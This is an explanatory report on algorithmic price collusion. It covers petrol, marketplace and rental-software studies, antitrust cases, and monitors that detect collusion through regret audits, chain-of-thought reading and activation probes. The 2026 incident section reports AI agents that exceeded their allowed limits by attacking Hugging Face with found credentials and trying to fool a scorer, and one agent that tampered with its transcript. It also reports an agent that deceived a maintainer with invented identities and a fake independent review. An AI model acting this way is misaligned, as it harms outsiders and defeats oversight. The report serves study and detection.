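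Stations also choose whether to adopt pricing software, and one might do so just as a nearby competitor is getting weaker, when its margins (price minus cost) would have risen anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether an individual station would. A brand's headquarters may help to pay for the software, and that decision should have little to do with conditions near any one station. The estimates would still be biased if brands that supported the software also did something else that raised their margins.

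Adoption raised margins by roughly 15%, according to Clark and Ershov's summary of the version accepted for publication. A 2020 draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues put the increase at 9% for stations with competitors and 28% where both stations in a two-station market adopted. If a station's margin were 10 cents a litre, a 15% increase would add 75 cents to the price of filling a 50-litre tank.

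Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors. Software that only predicted demand better should have raised their margins too, so the increase elsewhere probably came from weaker competition.

The results for markets with two or three stations support this. Margins there rose only if every station adopted the software, and the increase was then almost 40% compared with markets where none had. This is what one would expect from collusion, which needs a partner. It also counts against the idea that a fast station was exploiting a slow one, because that should work when only one of them has the software.

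However, two stations with fast matching rules could produce the same result without learning anything, because neither would gain much from a price cut that the other matched within minutes. In markets where all stations had adopted, Assad and colleagues found that a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Clark and Ershov compare this to both the punishments that sustain collusion and ordinary price matching. Even a long delay between adoption and higher margins wouldn't show whether the programs had learned to collude, since they might have needed that time to learn, or managers might have needed it to trust them.

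Stations may also have shared a vendor. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems, but the price data don't show which program each station used. For this reason, Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of pricing software. They add that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software firms or petrol brands.

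### Sellers on Bol.com

Wieting and Sapi (2021), in *Algorithms in the Marketplace*, found that sellers with pricing algorithms sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the Buy Box price on Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium. The Buy Box is the offer that the site displays most prominently for a product. The study followed about 2,800 popular products for more than two months.

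These sellers benefited from each other's presence. Wieting and Sapi consider this consistent with collusion, but it is also consistent with fast matching rules that make undercutting pointless. As with the petrol stations, the pattern suggests that competition was weaker when algorithms priced against each other, but it doesn't show how they weakened it.

### Rental software

Data on American apartments can separate the mechanisms better, because researchers know which pricing software many landlords used. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) collected this information from industry surveys, press releases and managers' social media profiles, and combined it with rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 in 50 metropolitan areas. RealPage's YieldStar and Rainmaker's LRO dominated the market for this software until 2017.

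Calder-Wang and Kim compare two explanations for the software's effects. It might help each landlord respond faster to the market, or it might recommend the rents that maximise its users' joint profit. These predict different things:

| Comparison | If software only makes rents more responsive | If software coordinates rents | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users in a recession | Users charge less | Users charge the same or more | Users charged less in 2008–2010 |
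| Users and non-users in a recovery | Users charge more | Users charge the same or more | Users charged more in 2014–2016 |
| Neighbourhoods with more users of the same software | Users' rents and occupancy move together | Users' rents rise and occupancy falls | Rents were higher and occupancy lower |

The recession result is good evidence that the software made rents more responsive, and some renters benefited. But responsiveness alone can't explain the last row. Higher costs in those neighbourhoods could explain it, so Calder-Wang and Kim also estimated how renters in ten cities choose between apartments.

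Suppose a building raises its rent and loses ten tenants, four of whom move to a building that uses the same software. A landlord who cares only about its own profit would count all ten as lost, but software that maximises the two buildings' joint profit would count only six, so it would recommend a higher rent. With estimates of where tenants would go, researchers can calculate the rents that each kind of pricing would produce and see which better fits the actual rents.

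Before RealPage bought LRO in December 2017, joint profit maximisation fitted better among users of the same software, but there was no statistically significant evidence of coordination between users of RealPage's own software and users of LRO. After the purchase, the test of coordination across all users was inconclusive, which is consistent with RealPage's statement that the two systems remained separate.

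This points towards the shared vendor. If the programs had learned to collude from market data, or followed simple matching rules, there would be no obvious reason for the coordination to be limited to users of the same product. Calder-Wang and Kim also note that RealPage designed its software not to set rents from the prices of comparable apartments. Still, they didn't have access to the algorithms and say they can't determine how the coordination arose or whether it was legal.

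Pooled data could also change rents without collusion, because landlords who know more about demand will set different prices. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues are developing a model to separate this effect from that of collusion (*Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, 2026). Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue that sharing occupancy data can strengthen competition. In their theoretical model, summarised in Managerial Econ's *Algorithmic Pricing Paper by some middling economist* (2026), the gains from collusion also shrink as buildings fill up, because a full building can't take a rival's tenants.

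Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing added $25 a month to the average rent in 2019 for about 4.2 million apartments. That comes to almost $1.3 billion a year, although they report about $1.5 billion. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also tried to isolate the effect of coordination, but its estimate was much higher. It put the cost at $70 a month per apartment and more than $3.8 billion for 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. The two totals imply similar numbers of apartments, so nearly all of the difference comes from the estimated effect on each rent.

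### What older software can tell us about newer agents

The rental data end in 2019, and the German stations mostly changed their pricing in 2017, so these systems are older than agents built on language models. Unlike a simulation, they show that pricing software can harm real customers, but they don't show how often the newest agents would do so.

Language models differ from deployed pricing systems in ways that could make collusion more or less likely. They can negotiate with rivals and may not need a learning period, but their owners can also tell them not to collude.

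### Why the law looks for an agreement

Competition law generally prohibits agreements between competitors, not high prices themselves. If the two water sellers agree by email to charge $3.00, they are breaking the law. If each instead watches the other and keeps its price at $3.00, customers pay the same, but there may be no agreement for a court to find. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not violate the competition laws of most countries, even if the result is tacit collusion.

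This legal rule exists partly because it is hard to show that collusion caused a high price, and because investigators can't read the pricing rule in a manager's head. The second reason is weaker for software, because investigators can read its pricing rule in the code unless it runs on a neural network. A British government panel said in 2019 that the legal approach might have to change if more evidence emerged of algorithms colluding tacitly on their own.

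Existing law applies more easily to a shared vendor, because every customer has signed a contract with it. In its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on the landlord Willow Bridge, the US Justice Department sets out two claims under the Sherman Act, the main federal law against cartels. The landlords allegedly agreed to give the software vendor RealPage private data every day, such as how many tenants had renewed and at what rent, for use in pricing their competitors' apartments. By adopting the software, they also allegedly agreed with RealPage to align their prices. On this theory, the department doesn't need evidence of messages between landlords.

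McQuade (2025) argues that current antitrust law still doesn't deal adequately with such schemes and that new legislation is needed. The federal government and RealPage settled their dispute without a trial, which leaves open whether current law is adequate.

### The RealPage cases

The federal government sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers to the suit in January 2025. The Justice Department announced a settlement with RealPage in November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*.

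Under the settlement, RealPage's software may not use competitors' private data when it calculates rents. RealPage may train its models on private data only if the data are at least 12 months old. It must also remove or redesign features that limited rent decreases or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor. Rico (2025) reported that RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. The Justice Department has also settled with several landlords, most recently Willow Bridge, whose proposed judgment it filed in July 2026.

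Nine states reached their own settlement with the landlord LivCor in June 2026 (*Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal with Prejudice*, 2026). RealPage has argued that its federal settlement leaves the states with nothing to sue over. The states asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that on 15 October 2026 a court in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth $359.9 million between renters and 41 landlords and property managers in a separate class action. The payments will depend partly on estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, which are not findings by the court. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the court has not decided who is right and that the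 settling companies deny wrongdoing.

*Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) describes the litigation as settled, but IBTimes UK reports that the renters' claims against RealPage and the remaining defendants continue. *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks* (Beck, 2026) reports that two days before the approval, the judge refused to let state attorneys general join talks on a possible further settlement but said he would consider their objections to it.

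### State laws in California and New York

The California Legislature's *AB 325*, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to all industries, makes it unlawful to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability* describes this as a method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law also forbids coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's recommended price.

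California's law on pricing algorithms also makes lawsuits easier to start. Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* reports that plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action by the companies. This could matter a great deal when the only early evidence is that prices moved together. To win, plaintiffs must still prove either a conspiracy or coercion. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) reports that legislators dropped an earlier plan to ban algorithms that rely on competitors' private data.

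New York's narrower measure, A1417B, concerns algorithmic pricing recommendations for residential property, according to Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith in *AB 325 and SB 763*. Neither state's measure seems to apply to two petrol stations whose separate programs have each learned not to undercut the other. New York's covers only housing, and in California the stations would share neither an algorithm nor an agreement.

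## Incident reports from 2026

In two incidents in July 2026, AI agents taking cybersecurity tests acted against real outsiders. Both incidents left detailed records of what the agents wrote to each other and how they reasoned. Records of rents and fuel prices cover thousands of real sellers but contain little information about how the software chose its prices.

### How isolated agents became a group

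From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a known flaw in a program. Each agent had to retrieve a secret piece of data called a flag, using only the flaw named in its instructions. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents actually did. The three investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI.

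ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. On 8 July, an agent with one of these tasks noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages. It left a message there asking for ideas, using the permissions it already had for installing software. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

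According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had already done this in May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking others to upload a file it couldn't reach. Other agents found such notes and added their own. The internal research model responsible for most of the July activity was in training during this period. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced it to agents using an improvised message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI replaced the package store, which erased the messages. Agents in the restarted tests soon built a new board.

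Within hours, the agents had also worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the named flaw. They could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would check their transcripts, the records of their reasoning and actions, and disqualify any flag obtained this way. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, but the agents spent most of the next few days trying to fool the scorer they expected.

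This imagined obstacle gave agents with different tasks a common goal, because they would all benefit from a way around it. A newcomer with the same task as the board's founder, but a much larger budget, took over the founder's notes and started assigning work. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents also named "owners" for shared resources and posted "HOLD" or "VETO" to stop one another from interfering with them.

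### Why they attacked Hugging Face

Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier test runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. One found working login credentials on 10 July, and the next day hundreds dropped other projects to join the attack. About 700 agents joined in total, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours.

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons given in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several reasons:

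| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main reason for about 60 of them was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records. The investigators didn't check these classifications in detail. If the classifications are roughly right, the agents were not mainly stealing answers, although Fortune (2026) had suggested in July that they were.

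Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. A fellow agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the third agent complied. The vetoing agent was apparently the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials, so it was willing to break into a company's systems but not to send one of its users a misleading email.

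### Promises that nobody could enforce

The attack depended heavily on communication and problem-solving. Commitment played a smaller part, although the agents did make promises. Some experiments were likely to ruin the chance of passing for whichever agent ran them, so coordinators recruited volunteers. One volunteer agreed to such an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent wrote "please honor commit", arguing that the volunteer had already spoiled its chance of passing and that the result would help hundreds of others. The volunteer decided to go ahead, but the investigators couldn't confirm that it ran the experiment.

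This was not a credible commitment in the game-theoretic sense, because nothing prevented an agent from breaking its promise, and Wijk and colleagues describe no penalty for doing so. Recruiters also preferred agents with little budget left, and the others would have had almost no time to punish such an agent for breaking its promise. Cooperation in the repeated game should fail under these conditions.

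On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. A signature proves who made a promise, which could help agents build reputations, but it doesn't bind the signer to keep the promise. The attack was nearly over by then, so the signatures can't explain it.

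Shared aims explain the cooperation better. Explicit trades of favours were rare, and the investigators noticed no agents that took help while avoiding work for the group. An agent unlikely to pass its own task would need little concern for others to volunteer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 2% chance of passing and that its experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by 1 percentage point each. It would give up 0.02 expected passes to create 3, so volunteering makes sense if it values another agent's pass at more than 1/150 of its own. If its own chance were 60%, it would have to value another's pass at more than a fifth of its own.

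The agents did weigh such costs. One abandoned a risky experiment minutes before finishing because it judged the danger to its own task too great. This is close to joint misalignment, in which agents with compatible goals don't need to bargain, but it is less clear why they cared about each other's results. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might be the reason.

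Some of the volunteers expected to lose, which is also a problem for Foxabbott and colleagues' definition of collusion, because it requires every colluder to gain.

### What they hid, and from whom

Wijk and colleagues read agents' transcripts and found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with them. About 7% succeeded in parts of their transcripts, where the record showed one action while the agent carried out another. All the examples the investigators found were small tests, and they found no agent that had rewritten an earlier part of its record.

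When the agents tampered, their stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer, and they seldom reasoned about hiding anything from people. The clearest exceptions involved outsiders. For instance, one agent submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face project and labelled it as temporary diagnostics, a label that would be useful only if whoever checked the code believed it.

But the agents didn't tell people what was happening either. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none tried to. Some reasoned that it wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it, and some reported problems on the message board instead. Google DeepMind's whistleblowing agents had a channel for complaints, which may be part of the reason they behaved differently.

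The finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people is less reliable than the message counts. Most transcripts were far too long for the investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to review them. That model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

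### Invented people and a real software maintainer

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the clearest case so far of an AI agent trying to deceive a real person on its own initiative. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had given seven models a cybersecurity challenge in 122 runs. In ten of the runs, it found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
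|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It also hadn't told them to avoid manipulating people. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets under these conditions (Willison (2026)). Open internet access makes such attacks possible, but it doesn't explain why an agent would invent people to support one.

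In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent found a public software project that it seems to have mistaken for part of its challenge. It proposed a change containing malicious code. It also researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and emailed them under invented identities.

When another user warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It then used a second account to pose as a different person, and said it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. According to a summary of its reasoning that Willison reproduces from AISI's technical paper, the agent planned to post this review a few minutes after its denial so that the two would look independent. The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification". The Record reports that the agent also rewrote the code's history to remove evidence and claimed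 it had included the malicious content by accident. The maintainer refused the change.

Strictly speaking, deception requires someone to come to hold the false belief, so this was attempted deception. The agent's aim is unusually clear, because it could gain from making the review look independent only if someone believed that it was. AISI can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and the evidence is mixed. That leaves it uncertain whether the agent was willing to harm real people, but even if it thought the maintainer was part of a simulation, it was still trying to make that maintainer believe something false.

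The agent used problem-solving to find an indirect route, through code that others would trust, and to recognise that a second opinion would influence a maintainer. The rest of its approach depended on persuasive communication. AISI does not report that the agent made any binding promise or threat.

The false endorsement wasn't collusion either, because one agent controlled both accounts. Agents did cooperate elsewhere in the tests. One left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its old accounts and material, and later agents found and used them. As on OpenAI's message board, sharing a task was enough for agents to cooperate.

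### How often, and why

The two investigations show that agents did these things without anyone asking them to, and describe in detail how it happened, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common such behaviour is. Nearly all of the seven hundred attackers ran on one model and read the same messages, so their decisions were far from independent. Wijk and colleagues also studied only agents that had used the board. Thousands of others may never have found it, and nobody knows what they would have done if they had.

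AISI's figures have a similar problem. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), but one agent took most of the recorded actions in a sustained effort, and some later agents built on what earlier ones had left. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

Simulations are better for measuring rates because researchers can repeat them without endangering anyone. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through other people's software in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

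The causes are also uncertain. Impossible tasks are an obvious possible cause of both incidents. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task. But some agents did so even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly. Rerunning the Hugging Face tests with only solvable tasks would help settle the question, but OpenAI has deactivated the research model that was mainly responsible and told the investigators that its own researchers can't use it either.

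Training is another possible cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face investigation excluded that question. OpenAI also chose which dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of their edits.

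### "Motive" and "conspiracy"

OpenAI denied in July that its models had acted with malicious intent, and a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune went further and wrote that the AI didn't know it was hacking. The transcripts contradict Fortune's claim, because agents repeatedly noted that they had no permission to attack Hugging Face. The transcripts are compatible with OpenAI's denial, because an agent can knowingly break into a system without wanting to damage it.

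By late August, OpenAI itself described the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's technical report still called them a "byproduct" of the models' attempts to solve the tests. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident a "major warning shot" in an essay on her blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader of the essay proposed a simpler explanation, that the system tries very hard to finish its task and finds that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator all help.

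That explanation fits most of what the agents did, but not the volunteers that gave up their own tasks. To cover them, "the task" would have to mean the group's project, and how an agent came to adopt that project remains unexplained. "Motive" is also a strong word, because the investigators could observe only the reasons that agents wrote down, and a model's written reasoning may leave out whatever produced its behaviour.

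The word "conspiracy" only partly fits the attack. The agents divided up work, recruited helpers and knew that the attack was out of bounds, but they seldom tried to keep people from finding out. Most joined a project already under way without negotiating any agreement. "Collusion", in its broad sense, describes the attack without implying a secret pact.

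## Detecting deception and collusion

Investigators reconstructed the incidents of July 2026 from the agents' messages and reasoning text after the attacks. To notice such behaviour sooner, a monitor can examine what agents do, what they write, or the numbers inside the models that run them.

### Comparing a team's actions with better ones

Nakamura and colleagues gave pairs of agents a private channel. They measured collusion in the agents' actions by regret, which is the difference between the result the agents achieved and a better one available to them.

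Suppose agents A, B, C and D divide up a software team's tasks, and each earns points for its own part. The best possible total is 40 points. A and B share a private channel and falsely tell C and D that two valuable tasks are already taken.

| Agent | Points earned | Most it could have earned by changing only its own choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 10 | 4 |
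| D | 5 | 9 | 4 |

The team earned 30 points, so its overall regret is 10. The average regret is 0.5 for A and B and 4 for C and D. The difference, 3.5, is the pair's *coalition advantage*.

C and D might simply have chosen badly, so Nakamura and colleagues also run each task without the private channel. If the team then earns 36 points and the pair's advantage is 0.5, the channel has lowered the team's score by 6 points and raised the pair's advantage by 3.

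Coalition advantage counts only the losses that C and D could have avoided on their own. Suppose A and B really do take the valuable tasks first, and C and D make the best of what is left but earn only 6 and 5 points. C and D then have zero regret, so A and B show no coalition advantage, although C and D are just as badly off. The overall regret would still show the team's loss, but not who caused it.

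The method also requires a score for every combination of choices, which is realistic for a short task with explicit rewards but not for a project lasting months. And the auditor has to know which agents to suspect, because ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and some will do better than the rest by luck.

### Auditing a pricing program

Competing sellers have no joint goal to measure their actions against. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose checking whether each seller could have earned more, given what its rivals charged. For example, a water seller might earn $100 a day when it and its rival both charge $3.00, but it could have earned $150 by charging $2.50, so it forgoes $50 every day. At the competitive price, it couldn't earn more by charging a different price.

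The audit deliberately ignores how the rival would have reacted later. A patient seller that keeps its price at $3.00 for fear of punishment therefore fails the audit, and so does one that has never discovered the profitable price cut. Economists disagree about which of these explains the high prices in simulations, but a regulator doesn't have to settle that dispute. The pair in the standard market where B's software always charges 5 cents less than A would also fail, because A could have earned about $9 more a round against B's actual price, and B about $6 more against A's.

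Formally, let c be the seller's cost and xₜ(p) the amount it would have sold in round t at price p, with its rivals' prices unchanged. Its profit is uₜ(p) = (p − c) × xₜ(p). Let σ be a rule that replaces each price the seller charged with another, such as "60 cents whenever it charged 66 cents". Over T rounds, the seller's *calibrated regret* is the largest value that any such rule gives for

(1/T) × Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)].

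A seller passes if this approaches zero as the rounds accumulate.

A simpler test would compare the seller's profit with what it could have earned by charging one price throughout. Hartline and colleagues give an example where this test fails. Two sellers have costs of 10 and 20 cents, and each buyer values each product at a random amount between $0 and $1. Under competition, the sellers would charge about 50 and 55 cents. Instead, the second seller charges 66 cents. The first can recognise buyers who value both products at 50 cents or less. It charges them 30 cents and everyone else 66 cents.

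Per 1,000 buyers, the first seller earns about $178. The best single price would have earned it about $177, so the seller passes the simpler test. But it would have earned about $191 if it had charged 60 cents whenever it charged 66, and calibrated regret detects this. A hotel can still charge more on busy days without failing the calibrated regret test, because each price only has to be good for the days on which the hotel charges it.

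The auditor also needs to know what the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. The program provides this data by varying its prices at random and logging the probability of each one. If it charges 60 cents in 5% of rounds, the auditor can count each sale at that price 20 times to estimate what the seller would have sold by charging 60 cents in every round. Hartline and colleagues show that a program that already prices well can collect this data with little loss of profit. Their original test worked only if every possible price had some chance of being used. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) removes this condition by using a pessimistic estimate of regret, so more programs can be audited.

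Hartline and colleagues prefer this approach over reading a program's code, which reveals little about a neural network, and over testing the program in a simulation. They cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly in official tests but not on the road.

The audit's greatest weakness is that regulators rarely know a seller's costs. Hartline and colleagues give the seller the benefit of the doubt by assuming whichever plausible cost makes its regret smallest. Colluding sellers can therefore pass by pricing as if their costs were higher. In the standard market, where a unit costs $1.00, the monopoly price is $1.92. Two honest competitors would charge the same price if their cost were $1.53, so a regulator who couldn't rule out that cost would have to pass two sellers that were colluding perfectly. Experiments in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* likewise suggest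 that a regulator who knows very little about costs may miss supracompetitive prices.

Failing the audit doesn't prove collusion either. The short-sighted GPT-5-mini sellers that charged $1.05 would fail because they could have earned far more at a higher price, even though their customers benefited from the low one. Hartline and colleagues accept such failures because good pricing programs that pass are available. Failing the audit seems a reasonable basis for requiring a firm to fix its software, but a weak one for punishing it as a cartel member.

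### Reading messages and reasoning

Prices alone don't reveal what a seller was trying to do. An agent built on a language model may explain this in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, but the explanation may be incomplete. In a study by Chen and colleagues (2025), models that used a planted hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, examined whether sellers whose reasoning text is accurate also compete honestly. They ran the standard market for 300 rounds at a time, testing nine models in markets with two sellers and eight of those models in markets with three. They compared each seller's reasoning with its conduct in two ways.

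Lee and Park compared the influences that a seller described with those visible in the records. If a seller wrote that its rival's price affected its own, the rival's earlier prices should help to predict the seller's next price. In the two-seller markets, another language model extracted these claims from the text. Lee and Park also compared the seller's stated stance with its pricing. They used key words to label the text competitive, cooperative or neutral, and labelled each price by whether it was below, above or close to the rival's previous price.

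The table shows six of the nine models in markets with two sellers.

| Model | Profit index (1 = perfect collusion) | Match between stated and actual influences (1 = perfect) | Gap between stated and actual stance (0 = none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
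| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded almost perfectly, while Llama-3.1 8B cut its prices so far that it lost money, yet the two models were about equally bad at describing what influenced their prices. GPT-5 gave the most accurate description and still kept prices well above the competitive level. With three sellers, the index fell to 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.27 for GPT-5, and GPT-5's description was again the most accurate. An auditor therefore can't treat accurate reasoning text as a sign of honest competition, or inaccurate text as a sign of collusion. But with so few models and only three to five runs per prompt, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate relationship between accuracy and collusion.

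Lee and Park claim in their subtitle that monitoring the chain of thought "cannot detect collusion", which is more than their experiment shows. They measured whether the chain of thought was accurate, but didn't test whether a monitor reading it would recognise collusion. They even suggest that a regulator could have spotted coordination in the Claude models' reasoning, because these models stated cooperative aims and priced accordingly.

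That suggestion is uncertain too, because two sellers that both stay at the monopoly price count as neutral. Neither charges more than the other did in the previous round, so neutral text would match their conduct perfectly without revealing anything. The six open models' text never contained cooperative language, even though Mistral 7B earned slightly more than it would have under competition.

To test monitors that read text, Rose and colleagues repeated the experiment in which Alice and Bob approve each other's work. At least one agent colluded in 229 of 480 episodes, but a Claude model that read the agents' explanations found reasoning about collusion in only 2 of the 229. The agents weren't necessarily concealing anything, since each may have relaxed the rule on its own.

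Models have also shown some ability to hide information in ordinary text. Claude models read transcripts of games in which one agent signalled to another this way. They couldn't tell collusive games from honest ones unless they had seen examples of similar signals. When shown examples of a different kind of collusion, Claude Sonnet detected 11 of 20 collusive games.

### Probes for a single model

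A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a simple classifier that estimates some property, such as whether the model is being deceptive, from these numbers. To build one, researchers record activations from honest and deceptive behaviour and find the weights that best separate the two. The score of a new response is

s = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

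where the z's are the activations and the d's are the weights. With activations of 3 and 1 and weights of 0.8 and −0.6, for example, the score is 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8. Real probes use thousands of activations. A score above a chosen threshold triggers an alarm.

Rose and colleagues describe several successes in detecting deception by single models. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) detected strategic deception, including concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on tests. Anthropic reported in 2024 that simple probes reliably caught models trained to be deceptive.

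This is still some way from a general lie detector. Levinstein and Herrmann called their 2024 critique of the field *Still no lie detector for language models*. A probe may learn to recognise the wording of a prompt that tells the model to deceive, and could then fail when a model deceives without one. A probe trained on false statements might also miss a model that misleads insurance customers with true ones. For now, an alarm from a probe is a good reason to check what a model has said, but it doesn't establish that the model lied.

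### Combining probes across a group

Collusion involves several agents, and a probe score that looks ordinary for one agent may be more informative when compared with the others' scores. Rose and colleagues built a set of tests called NARCBench to study this. They used four models with publicly available weights, because a probe needs access to a model's internal numbers.

Rose and colleagues trained the probes on committees of four agents that voted on questions in 17 fields, including medicine, finance and military affairs. In half the runs, two of the agents had instructions to steer the vote and a private channel for planning. The researchers then tested the same probes on two sets of new situations. One set covered six other kinds of work, in which colluders tried, for instance, to sabotage a code review or slant a news story. The other consisted of card games in which one of the four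 players sent hidden signals to a partner, who used them to decide how much to bet.

Suppose the four agents' scores are 2.1, 1.8, 0.3 and 0.2. A monitor could use only the highest score, 2.1, or it could subtract the average of the two lowest from the average of the two highest, which gives 1.95 − 0.25 = 1.7. If an unusual topic raised everyone's score to about 2, the highest score would cause a false alarm, while the difference would be near zero. But the difference would also be near zero if all four agents were colluding.

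Rose and colleagues tested these two methods and three others. One combined several summaries of the scores, another fed all four agents' activations into a single classifier, and the third measured how similar the agents' activations were. For each method, the table gives the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1.

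| Model | Committees, best method | Other kinds of work, worst to best method | Hidden signals, worst to best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48 to 0.88 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.73 to 0.93 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.58 to 0.86 | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.00 | 0.56 to 0.72 | 0.40 to 0.99 |

The results for hidden signals are impressive, because monitors that read the transcripts did poorly on these games. However, an operator has to choose a method before knowing which will work. For gpt-oss-20b, the best method separated the games almost perfectly and the worst did worse than guessing. Rose and colleagues argue that probably no single method is best for every size of colluding group and strength of signal.

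The probes did less well on other kinds of work, especially when false alarms had to be rare. With Llama-3.1-70B and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best method caught only 38% of collusive runs. This figure is rough, because there were 36 honest runs of this kind, too few to measure a 1% false-alarm rate.

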